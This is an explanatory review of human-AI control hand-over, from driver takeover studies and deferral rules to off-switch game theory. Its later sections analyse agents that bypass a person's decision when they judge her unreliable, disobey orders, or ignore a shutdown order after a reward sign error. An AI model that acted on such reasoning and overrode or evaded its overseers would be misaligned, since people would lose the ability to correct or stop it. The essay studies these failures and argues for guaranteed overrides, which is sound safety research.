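The cancer task also provides some of the best evidence here that real experts have blind spots that can be found. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group with only 10% of the images, and two image features were enough to identify that group. Joint training cut the model's error rate in this group from 29% to zero, but the model made more errors on images that the pathologists almost always got right. However, the group contains only about 13 of the 127 images, and the researchers found it by searching the same data for a pattern.

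This approach requires the correct answer for each case. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) extended it to choosing actions to maximise reward. Their system uses past decisions to learn a policy and a rule that sends each new decision to a person or the AI.

### Does complementarity survive better agents?

Better agents make takeovers harder to justify. If a person errs in 20% of cases, a takeover reduces errors only where the agent's error rate is above 20%. That threshold is four times the average error rate of an agent that errs in 5% of cases, and 20 times that of an agent that errs in 1%. With the 1% agent, handing a tenth of cases to the person would increase errors even if that tenth contained every agent error, because the person would get a fifth of them wrong, which is 2% of all cases.

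Some medical trials have had results similar to those from chess and the 2024 analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with a language model diagnosed 82% to 85% of cases correctly, against 75% for those with ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90%, though the trial was too small to show that it was really better than the teams. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* which argues that AI alone may well overtake doctors who use AI, at least in some areas.

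*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and the AI suggests the same disease because of the same test. If she treats these as two independent signs, she counts the test twice and becomes too confident. In the model, AI advice helps only if its new information outweighs the harm from this double-counting. When the person and the AI have little knowledge in common, teams do best at first. With more overlap, weak AI advice does harm, and with a lot of overlap, AI advice is never worth giving. At all three levels of overlap, AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

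That conclusion depends on a person combining the AI's advice with her own view. In joint execution only one side acts at a time, so a driver who takes over without hearing the agent's opinion can't double-count anything. The wildfire game is also a modest counterexample to the idea that people have nothing to add to a much stronger agent. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that as engines improve, the human contribution may move to other parts of the task rather than disappear.

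Another argument is that people will always know best what they want. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes human preferences as an area where people are by definition more accurate than AI. This is convincing for judging whether an AI system acts in line with human values, but less relevant to deciding who should be in control, since an agent driving a car can ask its passenger whether she prefers a smoother ride and keep driving.

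The better argument for takeovers is that agents don't improve evenly. More practice in a simulator without ambulances will remove errors in ordinary traffic but leave every ambulance error in place. An agent might err in only 1% of states, but those could be exactly the states with an ambulance nearby. A person who errs 20% of the time should then take over near ambulances, which would cut the overall error rate from 1% to 0.2%. If the same errors were scattered across the road, no takeover would be worth making. Telling the two cases apart would take a lot of driving, because 500 recorded steps would contain only about five of the agent's errors.

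## Do demonstrations predict how a person performs after taking over?

The 20% error rate in the last example would have to come from recordings of someone who was already driving. A person who takes over near an ambulance may have been looking at a phone two seconds earlier. The 2019 method treats them as the same driver. It assumes that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$P(a \mid s, \text{just took over}) = P(a \mid s, \text{driving all along})$$

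Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments couldn't test this assumption because their simulated person was a fixed program whose actions depended only on the current state. It drove equally well whether it had been in control for one step or for an hour.

### The first seconds

Because the 2019 rule doesn't look ahead, the person may get the wheel when the ambulance is already close, with no time to prepare.

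*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The average was 2.72 seconds in one collection of 520 cases, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 76 metres. Averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer, so a warning based on the average is too short for many people.

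Drivers also need time after their first input. The studies that recommend a length of warning suggest 5 to 15 seconds, which on average leaves about 6 seconds after the driver has started to act. But warning everyone very early isn't a good solution, because drivers may think an early request is a false alarm and ignore it.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a driving-simulator study, found that situation awareness and spare mental capacity play different roles in predicting how well a takeover goes. The 106 driving features of the 2019 experiment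 include none of these factors, because they describe only the road. Adding them wouldn't help much on its own, because the demonstrations come from someone who was driving all along and so can't show how having just taken over affects her driving.

### A model of early takeover

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these first seconds with 41 drivers in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. The car travelled at 100 km/h towards roadworks that blocked its lane. Drivers had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. They got 4 to 10 seconds' warning, then had to brake and change lane. Each driver did this 32 times, for 1,312 takeovers in total.

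Sun and colleagues tested their model on 200 collisions, which they say were about 57.3% of all collisions. This implies about 350 collisions, or 27% of all takeovers. The scenario was deliberately difficult, and apart from a practice drive the participants did only takeovers. Nobody knows how often they would have crashed if they had been driving all along, and testing the assumption directly requires that comparison.

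The model isn't a black box. Its simulated driver learns by reinforcement learning to make progress and avoid crashes, but has three limitations. She reacts late, she gives extra weight to objects that are approaching fast, and she misjudges distances. The typical error in judging a distance $r$ is

$$\sigma(r) = \min\left(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + (kr)^2},\ \sigma_{\max}\right)$$

so it starts at $\sigma_0$ for nearby vehicles, grows with distance at a rate set by $k$, and stops growing at $\sigma_{\max}$. The program estimates these limitations while the person drives:

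1. It starts with 20 guesses about the driver's current delay, distance errors and sensitivity to approaching objects.
2. It simulates the last half second of driving under each guess, and gives more weight to guesses that match what she did.
3. It uses the weighted average to simulate the next three seconds, and warns of any collision it finds.
4. It changes the guesses slightly at random and repeats the process as new data arrive.

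The table shows how often each method gave enough warning of a collision.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with limitations, updated continuously | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Driver without these limitations | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| All vehicles keep their speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The model of a driver without limitations did very badly, which is a good reason not to assume that someone who has just taken over is at her best. But all 200 test cases ended in a collision, so a program that warned constantly would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often the model would warn a driver who was doing fine. Sun and colleagues also didn't compare it with a black-box model trained on takeovers, so it isn't clear how much the assumptions about human limitations contributed.

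The model's estimates were checked against eye-tracking data. When estimated distance judgement was unusually poor, unusual eye movements usually occurred at about the same time. However, any overlap counted as a match, and the criteria for "unusual" were broad, so some of this agreement is probably coincidence. About half of the unusual eye movements had no counterpart in the model's estimates.

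### States that the agent leaves behind

Even a driver who is paying full attention can take over in a dangerous situation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of real takeovers by 364 drivers. The cars controlled speed and steering while the driver was supposed to watch the road. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached its lowest value in the five seconds after the system switched off rather than in the five seconds before.

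This doesn't mean that the drivers braked badly. If the gap is $s$, the closing speed is $c$ and the car is braking harder than the vehicle ahead by $b$, the time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

The time to collision starts to rise only when the braking deceleration $b$ exceeds $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the driver has 4 seconds and needs $b$ to be above 1.25 m/s². If nobody brakes for another second, she has 3 seconds and needs more than 1.67 m/s². Any delay leaves less time and requires harder braking, however skilled the driver is.

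Demonstrations are a poor guide to how a person performs after taking over because they rarely include the situations in which people take over. A person who drives the whole way tends to brake earlier and so rarely gets into them. Wang and Zhou found some evidence of this difference. They fitted a model of human braking to recorded takeovers, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven in the second before. The faster the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, compared with this estimate, the more likely the driver was to take over soon afterwards. The effect was real but improved predictions of takeover only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.756 to 0.765.

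The agent can also change the person's behaviour before a takeover. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." He may have understood the scene or may just be cooperating. A model trained on unprompted glances could easily misread this prompted one. Black-box models showed the same weakness in the merging task.

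### Ability that drifts over hours

The drifting-expert system of Mou and colleagues adapts Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferring. Let $\alpha_t(x, H_t)$ be the probability that the expert is right about case $x$ at time $t$, given the history $H_t$ of earlier cases and her known results. The best rule is to defer to her when

$$\alpha_t(x, H_t) \ge \max_y P(Y = y \mid x)$$

Suppose the AI system has an 80% chance of being correct. If the expert's accuracy starts at 90% and later falls to 60%, the system should defer to the expert at first and stop once the expert's accuracy drops below 80%. If the expert's accuracy falls only to 85%, the system should keep deferring, so tracking the decline brings no benefit.

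Mou and colleagues extend Mozannar and Sontag's proof that training leads to the best rule. They add the assumption that, once the case is known, the expert's history contains no extra information about the correct answer. The proof treats each decision separately, so it leaves out how giving a tired driver control affects the next state of the road and how more driving makes her more tired.

Their tests are less realistic than the drift curves suggest. Of the 2,571 annotators they checked for the image task, only 18 had accuracy that fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They picked three of these, including annotator 454, who had the largest gain and had failed four of ten attention checks.

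For chest X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of decline from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose work got worse over the day and partly recovered around midday. They exaggerated the changes because realistic ones were too small to affect who should read each X-ray. With the exaggerated pattern, tracking changes in performance raised the average AUC for general radiology from 0.792 to about 0.837. In a hate-speech task with invented patterns of fatigue and practice, it raised accuracy by about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

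The method works when an expert's accuracy changes a lot, but for many people a fixed estimate may be good enough within a single session. Driving could be different, since a sleepy driver can get much worse quickly.

### Skills that change with disuse

Slower changes are harder to notice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it when looking for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared unassisted examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

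The doctors found at least one such growth in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the study wasn't randomised, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain the result.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested another explanation in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. There is also evidence against deskilling. An editorial about a different colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results reassuring.

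The cause of the decline matters less for a hand-over rule than for preventing the decline. If the doctors lost skill or were overworked, recordings from before the AI was introduced would overestimate how well they work without it now. But if the later patients had fewer growths, the old estimate could still be right. Designers who use demonstrations recorded before an agent was introduced therefore need to retest people later on comparable cases.

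### When people intervene and when they should

Recordings of people working with an agent avoid some of these problems. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an AI agent, such as finding flights within a budget. The 400 sessions contain more than 4,200 actions by people and the agent. (The paper gives 1,476 human actions, though its averages per task imply only about 500.) The researchers sorted the users into four groups:

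- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often and regularly swapped control with the agent.
- Collaborative users made short, selective interventions and usually gave control back.
- Takeover users intervened seldom and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

They then trained two language models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, whose data contained no interventions. Training improved accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points, but these gains are much less impressive than they sound.

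| Predictor | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| LLaVA 8B before training | 18.3% | 0 |
| LLaVA 8B after training | 81.7% | 0.296 |

The better model was only as accurate as a program that never predicts an intervention. Most of the gain came from learning that interventions are rare. The F1 scores show that it also learned a little about when they happen.

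Guo and colleagues also built a version of the agent that asks for help when the model predicts an intervention. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than the earlier agent, on questions about factors such as control and effort. This is encouraging, but only 16 people rated the new agent, and just four of them had used the old one. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions.

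Even a perfect predictor of when people intervene wouldn't be a good rule for handing over control, because people can step in needlessly or fail to step in when they should. Some participants intervened because they hadn't told the agent which brand of toothpaste they wanted, which wasn't the agent's error. Another user might not notice that the agent had ignored a price limit, and a model trained on that session would learn to let the agent carry on.

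To estimate when people should intervene, researchers need to compare what happens from the same state when the agent continues and when the person takes over. The learned chess manager was trained on such comparisons, made by playing on from both proposed moves. Researchers could make similar comparisons with copies of websites or in a driving simulator, but on a real road they see only one outcome.

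### What better data would cost

The most direct remedy is to record real takeovers. Wang and Zhou fitted their braking model to 822 of them and tested it on other drivers. Its typical error in predicting the gap to the vehicle ahead over five seconds was 1.34 metres when it was given that vehicle's movements, and 1.84 metres when those movements also had to be predicted. So a simple model can learn how people in general brake after a takeover. Learning how one person brakes is much harder, because 822 takeovers from a pool of 364 drivers is about two each.

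Researchers can safely collect more takeovers in simulators, but Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Feng adds that the recordings should include what the agent did before the takeover, even if it stayed silent, and how it made that choice. Otherwise a warning may look effective just because the agent used it in easier situations.

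Online updating keeps the estimates current, but the agent has to give the person control to learn how well she is doing. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring to her occasionally for this purpose. If she errs 20% of the time and the agent 1%, fifty test hand-overs would measure her error rate to within about 11 percentage points and cause 9 or 10 extra errors. That may be acceptable for labelling photographs, but a driver would have to do most of these tests in a simulator. Employers could also use detailed records of a person's mistakes to monitor her, which Mou and colleagues warn against. The half-second updates of Sun and colleagues don't require test hand-overs, but they start only once the person is driving, so they can help the car to assist her but come too late for the decision to hand over.

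Designers could also estimate errors separately for the first seconds and for later control. Suppose the agent makes an error in 10% of seconds on a difficult stretch of road. The person does so in 30% of her first three seconds and 2% of the seconds after that. If the stretch lasts $n$ seconds, with $n$ at least 3, a takeover reduces the expected number of errors when

$$0.10\,n > 3 \times 0.30 + 0.02\,(n - 3)$$

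which means that $n$ must be above 10.5. A rule based on demonstrations would see only the 2% and hand over even for a two-second problem. A fixed switching cost could correct for this on average, but not for the difference between a driver who was watching the road and one who was reading. If the agent can see the trouble coming, it can hand over early, so that she makes her first errors where they do less harm.

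The main drawback of separate estimates is the amount of data they need. An hour of ordinary driving provides 3,600 seconds of data, but collecting as much from the first three seconds after a takeover would require 1,200 takeovers. Designers also have to decide when "later" begins. In one of Sun and colleagues' recordings, the driver braked about a second after the warning, moved into the next lane and, 9.4 seconds after taking over, collided with a car coming up from behind.

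## Could a low opinion of human judgement lead an agent to keep control wrongly?

So far, designers have estimated the person's errors and written the hand-over rule. If the agent makes the estimate itself and can decide whether to let the person step in, a mistake is harder to correct. An agent that underestimates her judgement may act without her in cases where she would have stopped it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$, which may be negative, but the agent doesn't. It has three options:

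- Act at once, which bypasses the person and yields $U$.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Wait for the person, who either allows the action or switches the agent off.

The agent's only aim is to do what is best for her, so it bypasses her only if it expects her to be better off that way. Let $\pi(U)$ be the chance that she allows an action worth $U$. The incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

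The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, and the person judges it correctly with probability $r$. Acting at once is worth 8 − 2 = 6. Waiting for the person's decision is worth $8r - 2(1-r) = 10r - 2$, because the person allows a good action with probability $r$ and a bad one with probability $1-r$. The gain from waiting is therefore $\Delta = 10r - 8$, so the agent should wait only if $r$ is at least 0.8. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar version of the game.

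If she is really right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 7. An agent that believes she is right only 70% of the time ($r = 0.7$) expects 5 from waiting, so it acts at once and gets 6. The average loss is only 1 per decision, because she would also have blocked some good actions. But bad actions go through in 20% of all cases instead of 2%.

The opposite mistake, believing 0.9 when the truth is 0.7, also loses 1 per decision. But the agent gets new evidence about her, and can revise its estimate, only while it keeps waiting for her decisions.

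An agent could easily underestimate her accuracy. With $r = 0.9$, she stops 18% of all actions because they are bad and another 8% by mistake. If the agent counts every stop as an error, it will estimate her accuracy at 74%, which is below the threshold.

### What the agent needs to believe

If the agent thinks its action is good with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half, the same stakes give $\Delta = 10(r - q)$. The agent waits only for someone at least as reliable as its own best guess, as it would under Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferring when asking carries no penalty. An agent that is 99% sure its action is good will bypass a person who is right 98% of the time, even if its confidence is misplaced and it needs her to correct it.

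Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive $\Delta$ is never negative if the person is rational, allowing every good action and stopping every bad one. It is positive if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. With $r = 1$ and $q = 0.999$, however, it is only 0.01, so almost any penalty for asking would outweigh it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds such penalties to the game.

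The theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an agent helps someone delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. Always waiting for her decision is worth 1 on average. Running the older type of code at once and asking only about the newer type is worth 1.75, because old code does little harm on the wrong system while new code can crash it. She makes no errors of judgement here, so an agent that acts without asking hasn't necessarily underestimated the person's judgement.

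An agent that is certain of $U$ learns nothing about it from the person's decision. If $U$ is definitely 10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields $10\pi$, so even a slight chance that she would stop the agent is a reason to act without waiting. For such an agent, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who follows the Boltzmann formula, and so makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the example above, the agent should wait if β is below about 7.2, which corresponds to $r = 0.8$. If the agent's beliefs about $U$ instead follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

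$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how sharply her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the value gained because her overrulings are not random, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is the value that would be lost if they were random. With $\mu = 6$ and a rational person, $\Delta$ is about 1.05 if $\sigma = 8$ but only 0.12 if $\sigma = 4$.

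In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) show, without assuming the Boltzmann formula or a normal distribution, that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. The last two matter separately. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being good, worth 10, and a 20% chance of being bad, worth −30. Acting at once is then worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. A supervisor who approves everything is right 80% of the time, but waiting for her is worth no more than acting at once. A supervisor who stops every bad action and a quarter of the good ones is also right 80% of the time, and waiting for her is worth 6, but an agent that knew only the two supervisors' accuracy would treat them alike.

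### When the model turns her into noise

Suppose the agent believes the person allows any action with the same probability $p$, whatever the action's value $U$. Waiting is then worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which never exceeds the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that might be struck by lightning. The robot would learn nothing about whether its plan was good from being switched off by lightning, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed.

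Black-box human models can easily have this defect. A cloned policy uses only features the agent already has, so the agent learns nothing more about $U$ from its predictions. A clone might correctly predict that the human will stop 26% of the actions in the example, but the agent would still have no reason to wait, because the prediction doesn't show that most of her stops prevent bad actions.

The 2019 method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it counts some mismatches against the agent. But when the person reacts to something that isn't on the feature list, her good judgement can still lower the method's estimate of her reliability.

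### Some people shouldn't have the switch

A low opinion of someone's judgement can also be correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler couldn't understand a fault in its driving or respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue against blind obedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their setup, an agent infers what a person wants from her orders. They prove that an agent with a correct model of her does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. However, the agent can only do better by sometimes disobeying her.

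The result depends on the model being correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about, as with an agent that ignores ambulances, disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient agent. Agents whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still outperformed a blindly obedient agent. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

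They also suggest a test in which the agent obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each would be best under some set of preferences it can represent. If many would not, the agent is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. The test can fail if the agent confuses two actions. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), the person always chooses the better of two actions, but the agent records both as the same action. It therefore predicts her choices perfectly, passes a similar test, and then always takes the worse action.

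### Does uncertainty about the goal solve the problem?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this by making the agent uncertain about what the person wants. In the ±10 example, an agent that gives its action only a 60% chance of being good will wait even if it believes the person is right only 70% of the time. But the uncertainty has to be justified. If the action really has an 80% chance of being good and the person is right 70% of the time, waiting loses an average of 1 per decision compared with acting. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

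Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) test the idea with an agent that has to learn the person's preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the person first sends the agent a set of choices between pairs of options, some of them mistaken. The agent estimates her utility from these choices. It then decides whether to carry out a new option, keep the current one or defer to her. With free communication, they prove the following:

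| | Agent certain of her utility | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best in some cases |

In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an agent that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Agents that tracked their uncertainty made close to the best decisions, even with rough approximations. When communication itself reduces utility, an agent that is certain never defers, even to a person who never errs.

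Benavoli and colleagues interpret every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which seems too strong, because a car that changes lane without asking can still let the driver take the wheel. Their result shows that uncertainty is necessary for deference when people make mistakes, but the bottom-right cell of the table shows that it isn't sufficient. Uncertainty also shrinks as the agent learns. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the agent obeyed less and less over time, until it followed only the orders that were actually best, but the same decline in obedience would be dangerous if the agent's model of the person were wrong.

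### Is she mistaken, or does she want something else?

Suppose a driver stays behind a truck when the agent would overtake. She may have misjudged the gap, an error of skill, and the agent might be the better driver here. Or she may prefer arriving late to passing close to a truck, in which case she is right by her own standards and the agent has the wrong goal. Her action differs from the agent's in the same way in both cases. The 2019 method assumes that the person and the agent share one reward, so it cannot represent the second explanation.

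Wängberg and colleagues make the ambiguity explicit in their mathematics. They represent a person who chooses correctly with probability $p$ as a perfectly rational person who wants the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst outcome the rest of the time. With two options, both descriptions predict exactly the same choices. Nobody thinks people actually switch goals like this, and Benavoli and colleagues criticise the assumption as counterintuitive.

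Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour can't be uniquely divided into a goal and a way of pursuing it, even with recordings from many environments. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem and can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what someone wants. Designers need extra assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they can't get from observation alone.

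*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choices between pairs of options, which may reflect a person's preferences, how much attention she paid, or a default habit. A driver who stays behind trucks 73% of the time may mildly prefer staying, or she may mildly prefer overtaking but have a stronger habit of staying. More recordings of the same choices won't show which explanation is right.

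Even a rational person can look unreliable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone with two competing values, such as speed and comfort. If she must choose between a fast, rough route and a slow, smooth one, she may weigh the values slightly differently each time and so reverse her choice. To the agent this looks like random error, and an agent that is certain about her preferences will never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't rank the options.

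### An override that doesn't depend on the estimate

The agent's estimate of the person can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix, so designers could guarantee her right to override the agent whatever the estimate is. Carey argues for this with an example in which the agent has a high opinion of the person and assumes that she gives random orders less than 1% of the time. However, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. In half of the cases with this error, the agent ignores her order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. Averaged over all cases, these losses come to 2.5, which is more than the agent can gain in the other cases. Hard-coding the agent to obey the shutdown order makes an average gain of 0.9 possible.

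The gain disappears if the agent can avoid the situations where the button works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a design that gives the agent no incentive to remove or bypass it.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority. The agent ranks its options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and uses their value for the task only to break ties. A large fixed bonus for complying wouldn't be enough, because a bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 30 but not four. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build strict priority into a real system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, warns that emergency switches may not work for agents that act faster than people can follow or do things nobody can undo.

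A fixed override makes the agent obey anyone who presses the button, even a toddler. Designers can deal with this by deciding in advance who has access to the button, so the agent doesn't have to judge each person's competence.

They also have to decide what the override does. In the off-switch game, stopping is always worth 0, but stopping dead in a motorway lane is dangerous, and a takeover may give the wheel to someone who drives badly near trucks. Benavoli and colleagues note that switching off an aircraft's autopilot is safe only if there is a qualified pilot or the system can reach a safe state without one. For a car, the guaranteed right could be to make it pull over safely. The hand-over rule would still decide who steers until then.
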